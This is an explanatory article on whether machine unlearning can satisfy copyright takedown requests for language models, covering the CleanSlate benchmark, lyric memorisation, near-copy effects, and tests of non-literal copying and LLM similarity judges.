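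Websites face a simpler version of this problem. In the United States, a copyright owner can send a takedown notice to a site that hosts an infringing copy. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*, the notice must identify the work and help the site locate the infringing material, often by listing web addresses. A model's weights have no such addresses, and nobody can say in advance which training documents taught the model a given verse.

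Some researchers avoid searching the training data. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* imitates takedown requests by putting every book by some authors, and single books by others, in the forget set. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes using computer-written textbook chapters about Harry Potter for unlearning, which worked better than using excerpts from the novels. But the aim was to remove knowledge of the novels. Textbook chapters are a poor choice when the wording is the target, because they can cover the plot and characters without repeating Rowling's sentences.

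CleanSlate, the benchmark that Jha and colleagues released in August 2026, tests how the choice of passages affects unlearning. They define a work's "corpus footprint" as everything in the training data that might help a model recite that work.

### One song in 147 documents

Jha and colleagues searched for the lyrics of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" in a collection that developers used late in the training of the OLMo 3 models. Matching runs of at least five words covered 94.2% of the song, and runs of at least 25 words covered 56.4%. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Besides lyrics pages, they found the lyrics in a Python file on GitHub, a programming answer that used them as filler text, and a review of a sandwich. A *Baltimore Sun* article included the chorus in a report on a flash mob. If a developer made a model unlearn the whole article to remove the lyrics, the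 model could also lose facts about the flash mob.

New songs spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024. In a web snapshot from January 2025, runs of at least 50 matching words covered the entire song, and some occurred more than 10,000 times.

Nearly all the works in CleanSlate had at least one five-word match in the OLMo 3 collection, and the median work had matches in 119 documents. Some of these matches must be coincidences, but the search also misses translations, paraphrases, and any copy with different punctuation or capitalization.

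Missing the altered copies matters because a model can learn from them. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this by inserting ten copies of an artificial sequence into a model's training data and measuring how reliably the model's training on that sequence could be detected. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Ten identical copies gave 0.90, and replacing four tokens in each copy lowered the score only to 0.87. With about a third of the tokens replaced, the score was still 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. Altered copies, such as a fan's misheard lyrics, can therefore strengthen a model's memory of the original.

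Developers already try to remove duplicates before training, which reduces memorisation. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that for text repeated fewer than 35 times, removing exact duplicates cut the share memorised from 3.6% to 1.2%. But people can reasonably define a duplicate in different ways, and each definition misses some copies.

### Old words in a new song

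A work can also match older texts. The Weeknd released "Red Terror" in January 2025, and the OLMo 3 collection stops at December 2024, yet runs of at least seven words from that collection cover about 20% of the song. Jha and colleagues attribute this to a 1910 poem that the song quotes. According to the lyrics on Shazam, the closing section begins with "Death is nothing at all", a passage that people often read at funerals. The passage comes from a sermon, rather than a poem, that Henry Scott Holland gave at St Paul's Cathedral in London after Edward VII died.

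Holland died in 1918, and his words are out of copyright, even when a song quotes them. Section 103(b) of the Copyright Act, printed in GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, limits the copyright in a work that uses older material to what the new author added. The Weeknd's publisher could ask a developer to suppress the verses but has no claim over the sermon. The sender of a takedown notice must likewise own the right in question or act for its owner.

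A developer who searched the OLMo 3 collection for "Red Terror" would find only text older than the song. The forget set would then contain only Holland's words and any matching stock phrases, so unlearning it would remove the sermon but nothing the claimant wrote.

Developers could reduce this problem with the comparison that Judge Bibas used for Westlaw's headnotes. They would search texts published before the work and leave any matching wording out of the forget set. CleanSlate's search methods do not include this step. A person would need to check the matches, because an older match might be an earlier version of the work by the same songwriter.

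Sometimes there may be no source to find, because a model can seem to have memorised a song that it never trained on. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 32B both assign high probabilities to parts of "Drive", another 2025 song by The Weeknd, although the models are older than the song. Its chorus is so repetitive that the prompt already contains nearly the same words as the continuation.

### How CleanSlate works

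CleanSlate contains 4,616 songs from the Billboard Hot 100 annual charts for 1970 to 2025, and 50 books, most of them from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mainly out of copyright. Jha and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. For each work, they gave the model 100 characters and calculated the probability of the next 100. A passage counts as extractable if this probability reaches 0.001, the threshold Cooper and colleagues used for books. But 100 characters is about 18 English words, half the usual minimum for evidence of memorisation, so some extractable passages may be lucky guesses or repeated choruses.

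Each request names 50 songs that the model can partly recite (38 for OLMo 3 7B, because only 38 qualified). After unlearning, the model should no longer recite these songs but should recite all the others as well as before. The second requirement is a useful test of precision because it shows whether a method also removes songs that the request didn't name. It is odd from a copyright owner's point of view, though, since most of the other songs are presumably in copyright too.

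The benchmark's 12,088 questions test whether a model can still produce information about the works, including details that their authors invented. Jha and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two other models could answer without seeing the text. The six models in the main experiment answered between 22% and 35% correctly when allowed five attempts.

The researchers compared two ways of searching the training data with using the work itself. BM25, a standard search formula, ranks documents by the words they share with the work and gives rare words more weight. Infini-gram finds the longest exact matches. The third method uses every passage of the work, cut at the same points as in the test. With each method, the researchers then ran SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, while also training on Wikipedia text to protect the model's other abilities.

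### What the searches removed

The table gives averages over the six models. The last two columns are changes in percentage points, and general ability is the average score on six standard tests.

| Source of the forget set | Extractable passages removed from requested works | Extractable passages removed from other works | Factual questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, sample of early training data | 21.4% | 23.4% | −1.1 | −0.5 |
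| BM25, late training data | 20.5% | 26.1% | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Infini-gram, late training data | 21.6% | 26.2% | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% | −6.5 | −5.5 |

Overall, all three searches removed a larger share of the unrequested works than of the requested ones, but the results varied widely by model. OLMo 3 32B lost 43–45% of the requested passages and 31–36% of the others, while the two smallest models barely changed. Llama 3.1 8B did worst, losing about 170 extractable passages from the requested works and about 5,700 from the rest with the first search.

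Using the test passages worked almost perfectly on the requested works but caused much more damage elsewhere. The models lost an average of 6.5 points on the factual questions, more than a fifth of their initial average of about 29%. Qwen3 8B fell from 34.7% to 12.8%. Some losses in general ability were also far larger than the average, such as Llama's fall from 64.6% to 27.0% on a reasoning test.

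Jha and colleagues treat the direct approach as a check on the benchmark rather than a practical method, because it uses the test's own passages. But a developer could easily imitate it, since a publisher can supply the book. The 99.4% is hard to interpret because the model was trained on the exact prompts and continuations used in the test. Other prompts might still bring the text back, as longer ones did with *Beloved*.

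The direct approach also produced larger forget sets, with between 8,000 and 67,000 passages, compared with 2,400 to 6,400 for the searches. Because the number of passes through the data was fixed, larger sets meant more unlearning steps, so some of the difference between the rows may come from the amount of data rather than better selection.

### The same passages with another method

The searches look much more successful with a different unlearning method. Jha and colleagues reused the forget sets with RMU and with UNDIAL, which trains a model to match the original model's predictions after lowering the score for the actual next token. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B.

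| Forget set and method | Removed from requested works | Removed from other works | Factual questions | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (early data), SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| BM25 (early data), UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| BM25 (early data), RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −2.3 | −12.7 |
| Test passages, SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −9.6 | −5.1 |
| Test passages, UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | −2.6 | +0.1 |
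| Test passages, RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −1.2 | −5.9 |

UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested text using the same passages, so SimNPO's weak results do not show that the searches failed to find useful passages. RMU reduced Llama's score on the reasoning test to about zero but left the other two models' scores almost unchanged, so its average score on that test does not represent any of the three models well.

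UNDIAL comes closest to what a copyright claim over wording requires. With the BM25 passages, it stopped almost all the recitation and reduced the factual score only from about 29.2% to 27.6%. But the factual score combines questions about the works to be forgotten with questions about other works, so it does not show whether the model lost more facts about the former, where the previous experiments found the most damage.

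No combination in the paper removed the requested wording thoroughly while leaving the wording of other works intact. The researchers suggest that works share too much text and too many sources in the training data. The retain set may also be part of the cause, because it contained only Wikipedia text, with no songs or novels. In the experiments with SUITE, the choice of retained examples strongly affected what survived, so adding lyrics and fiction to CleanSlate's retain set would be worth trying.

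Searching for copies could do more harm with news. Suppose the newspaper asks a developer to remove its report on the Corrin footbridge. Because BM25 favours rare words, "Corrin" and "312" would probably put the rival outlet's report near the top of the results. The developer needs that report in the retain set. Treating it as another copy would make the model unlearn the shared facts twice. A search for long exact matches would be safer because the two reports share few long phrases, but it would miss a close paraphrase that copied the original's structure.

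### When every exact copy is gone

Even a search that finds every exact copy may not be enough. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested this by retraining models from scratch. They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then prompted the models with 25 of the first 50 tokens of every document and listed the cases in which the most probable continuation matched the other 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had about 150,000 such cases.

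The researchers deleted every exact occurrence of the listed sequences and trained new models on what was left. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences word for word.

Near-copies in the training data explain much of a model's ability to reproduce text it was not trained on. For example, a genealogy site uses the same sentences for every surname, so a model can learn the wording of its page on the McSweeneys from its page on the Ragsdale family. Other reproduced sequences followed simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no case in which a model had creatively produced the missing text without near-copies or simple patterns to draw on.

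They also tried a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a listed sequence. The new model completed only about 1% of the sequences, and those were mostly predictable patterns, but the filter had deleted 31% of the training data. Filtering for one song would delete far less than filtering for 150,000 sequences. But five tokens can be as ordinary as "at the end of the", so even one song could cause the filter to delete passages from many unrelated texts.

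The 40% does not measure the share of protected works that would survive deletion, because many of the surviving sequences were website boilerplate, citations and standard definitions, which have little or no copyright protection and many near-copies. An obscure novel has few near-copies and would probably disappear more completely. A hit song would be harder to remove because many web pages carry slightly different versions of its lyrics.

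When a website takes down one copy of a song, the owner can send another notice for any copy that remains. In a model, the remaining copies can restore the wording of the one the developer deleted. A rightsholder should therefore ask the developer to stop the model from reciting the text, and test the result with prompts, instead of relying on a list of deleted documents. If the model still recites a passage, that does not prove the developer ignored the request.

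An output filter needs only the text of the work, so nobody has to find the training documents that contain it. The filter can block a verse whether the model learned it from a lyrics page or from a sandwich review that quoted it.

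## Does unlearning remove copying that goes beyond exact words?

A model that can no longer recite a novel may still be able to retell its plot or write new scenes for its characters, which can infringe copyright even if no sentence matches. Most tests of unlearning would miss this because they check for matching words or use short questions. Researchers measure non-literal copying either by counting how many of a book's events and characters appear in a model's stories, or by having a second model rate how similar two passages are.

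### Counting events and characters

*COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measures whether models copy events and characters from 118 novels still in copyright, using plot summaries from the CliffsNotes study guides. GPT-4 picked out about twenty key events from each summary, and the researchers also listed the characters' names. They gave a model the opening of a story based on one of the events and asked it to write an original story. A smaller model, Flan-T5-XL, checked which of the listed events appeared in the story. A story counted as copying events if it contained more than five of them, and as copying characters if it named more than three of the listed characters who were not already in the prompt.

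For comparison, they measured near-exact copying by giving the model 200 words from a book and checking its next 50 words against the original. They also asked the model questions about the books' content.

| Model | Near-exact continuations | Stories that copied events | Stories that copied characters | Score on questions about the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 18.6 |
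| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 6.9% | 15.6% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B with MemFree | 0.6% | 7.2% | 15.5% | 40.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, chatbot version | 0.2% | 1.2% | 4.2% | 30.2 |

A drop in near-exact copying does not show that a model also copies fewer events and characters. The MemFree filter, which blocks any token that would complete a listed sequence, removed nearly all near-exact copying but had almost no effect on the copying of events and characters. Chatbot training reduced all three kinds of copying in Llama 3 70B. In Mixtral 8x7B, however, it cut near-exact copying from 1.0% to 0.1% while copying of events rose from 1.3% to 2.0%.

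The rates for events are probably too high. When people checked a sample of the results, they agreed with only 68% of the events Flan-T5-XL found, and it counted over a quarter more events than they did. It also gave a quarrel between friends the same weight as a distinctive twist. The program that matched characters was much more accurate, but it only looked for names, and a first name was enough, so a story could match a Jack, a Mary, a Tom and a Kate by coincidence.

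### Dutch stories before and after unlearning

Unlike Chen and colleagues, Noah Scharrenberg and Chang Sun of Maastricht University tested unlearning in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*. They used works by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 as stand-ins for modern fiction, and had language models translate about 500 passages into both modern Dutch and English. For each passage, a model also wrote a prompt that asked for a scene in the style of the work and mentioned its characters, places or events.

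They then trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to answer each prompt with the matching passage, making an English version and a Dutch version. They used NPO, which makes chosen texts less probable, to unlearn a forget set of about 130 passages, and added a KL penalty to protect the other 350 or so.

GPT-5-nano compared each output with the original passage on six features: writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes, and world-building. For each feature, it first answered narrower questions, such as whether two invented worlds have similar geography or customs, then chose one of five verdicts, from "clearly different" (0) through "somewhat different" (0.3) to "near-identical" (1). The table shows average scores on the forget set, and its last column gives ranges that cover both languages.

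| Measure | Original Llama | After training on the stories | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, English | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Word overlap, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Style and voice, English | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Style and voice, Dutch | 0.08 | 0.97 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world, English | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world, Dutch | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.23–0.31 |

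After NPO, exact matches fell to zero. Similarity in style and story fell by at least two-thirds, so NPO removed far more than the wording. The similarity scores still exceeded those of the original Llama, by 0.02 to 0.13 in English and 0.15 to 0.27 in Dutch. Some individual outputs were still rated "very similar" or "near-identical", especially for world-building and characters. A rightsholder would worry more about these outputs than about a slightly raised average.

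The comparison with the original Llama is unreliable, though, because that model received prompts describing general themes, while the unlearned models received the prompts from their training. For the invented novel about the customs house, a training prompt might be an instruction to write a scene in which Odile Marrant opens a drowned captain's letter. Any model that followed it would write about Odile, the captain and the letter, and GPT-5-nano would detect similar characters and events even if the model had never trained on the novel. Cooper objected to prompts made from plot summaries for much the same reason. The difference in prompts could account for part of the gap, and in English perhaps all of it.

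Scharrenberg and Sun also report a statistical test in which none of the unlearned models counted as equivalent to the original. But the table of results compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, not with the original Llama, and it covers only the works the models were supposed to keep, so it does not measure what remains of the forgotten works. It does show that the retained works were damaged, since exact matches with their passages fell from 1.00 to 0.55 in English and from 0.95 to 0.45 in Dutch.

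### Testing with fan fiction

A model can also pass a test on the forget set and still do well on text derived from it. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on twelve fantasy novels and fan fiction about them, then used NPO to unlearn one of the novels. They tested the model with Min-K%, which treats a sentence as familiar if even its least likely tokens have fairly high probabilities. The fan-fiction sentences whose representations inside the model were furthest from those of the novel's sentences tended to look the least forgotten. But the model had also trained on the fan fiction, which the unlearning did not target, so this result alone proves little.

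Their main experiment used new sentences instead. A program had the model continue sentences from Book X, then repeatedly rephrase the results to move them away from the novel's sentences. The program kept a sentence only if it was fluent and became more probable after further training on the novel, which suggests that the model could have learned some of the sentence's content from the book. The researchers then applied seven common tests of forgetting to 100 of these derived sentences and to sentences from the novel.

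With three models and two unlearning methods, this gave 42 comparisons for Book X. In 38 of them, the derived sentences looked less forgotten than the novel's own sentences by more than half a standard deviation. The results were more mixed for the other two datasets, toxic comments and biological weapons. Across all three datasets, 61.1% of the comparisons differed by that much, and some differed in the opposite direction.

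A test on the forget set alone therefore overstates forgetting if the aim is to remove everything a model learned from a novel. Whether the derived sentences reveal a copyright problem is less clear. The tests score given sentences rather than having the model write stories, so they cannot show that it would produce a retelling or a sequel. Model-written sentences may also have been more probable to the tested model than a novelist's sentences from the start, which would make them look less forgotten. Running the same tests on a model that never trained on Book X would help check this.

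The gap also grew as the derived sentences became less similar to the novel. At the loosest setting, some tests showed almost no difference. A sentence that shares only a subject with the novel may contain nothing that belongs to the author.

### Style, stock material and plot

Suppose a model has unlearned the novel about Odile and now writes about a lonely woman in a silted-up port who discovers who her father was. Nobody owns that idea, the melancholy tone or the setting. If the woman also answers drowned captains' letters in their widows' handwriting, the model has probably copied protected parts of the story. GPT-5-nano could reasonably score both versions 0.3 for plot, since each has limited similarities to the original.

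Scharrenberg and Sun had GPT-5-nano rate how far each pair of texts relied on stock elements. The ratings stayed in the middle of the scale and rose slightly after unlearning, which may mean that the models fell back on genre conventions. But the rating is separate from the similarity scores and does not identify which shared elements are stock, so nobody can use it to work out how much protected material remains.

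Two of the six features concern style and voice. Scharrenberg and Sun include them because, on their reading of EU law, an author's originality can show in the style. But copyright does not protect style as such, so a high score for style alone would be weak evidence of infringement.

A close imitation may contain copied sentences. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) measured how much text models reused when imitating individual reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations contained about 700 exact sentence matches, while GPT 5.2's contained two or three. A similar check on unlearned models would distinguish imitation from sentence-level copying, though it would not detect a copied plot.

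What a model retains after unlearning may also come from texts outside the forget set. The Dutch works are old and freely available, so Llama may have trained on some of them, or on writing about them, before the experiment began. *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an unlearning competition, avoided this problem by using short stories that a language model had written. If a model can still retell one of these stories after unlearning, that is much better evidence that the method failed.

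### Can a language model judge substantial similarity?

Language models can usually tell near-copies from unrelated texts, but there is little evidence that they can decide the cases that people would take to court. Scharrenberg and Sun tested GPT-5-nano on 50 pairs of short passages that they had prepared with set levels of similarity. In 237 of 250 runs, its score was within 0.2 of the intended one. The researchers chose both the passages and the criteria and had no independent scores from lawyers or literary experts, so the result shows only that the model applies their criteria consistently, as they acknowledge. The model did worse on characters that were very similar but not identical, scoring them 0.64 on average when the intended score was 0.8.

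Other tools' similarity scores have matched human ratings fairly well. Scharrenberg and Sun cite AIStorySimilarity, whose scores for plot and character correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.85, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But readers can agree that two stories are alike without considering whether copyright protects the shared parts.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to include that legal step in *CopyJudge*, but only for pictures. They had GPT-4o follow the abstraction, filtration and comparison procedure from *Altai*, with three copies of the model debating the score. The method correctly classified 92% of images in a test on famous cartoon characters and 93% in a test on artworks, but the researchers had picked clear examples of infringing and non-infringing images. On 4,000 pairs that people had rated for similarity, its accuracy was 76%. About 27% of those pairs counted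 as infringing, so a program that never found infringement would have been right about 73% of the time.

Filtration also helped less than a lawyer might expect. On a sample of 200 pairs, adding abstraction and filtration raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Showing it a few examples scored by people raised accuracy by the same amount. However, this is a poor test of filtration because the human ratings measured how alike the pictures looked, so a judge that correctly ignored an unprotected resemblance could score lower.

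Models have done better at grading law exams, where the answers can be checked against set criteria. In *LEXam* (2025), a group of model judges agreed with three legal experts closely enough to pass a statistical test for replacing them. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German law, a model's average mark was almost identical to that of human reviewers, who often disagreed widely with one another. But when the benchmark compared GPT-5.4-mini with a single expert, the model passed the replacement test on answers written by people and failed it on answers written by language models, which are the only kind of text a judge of unlearning would have to assess.
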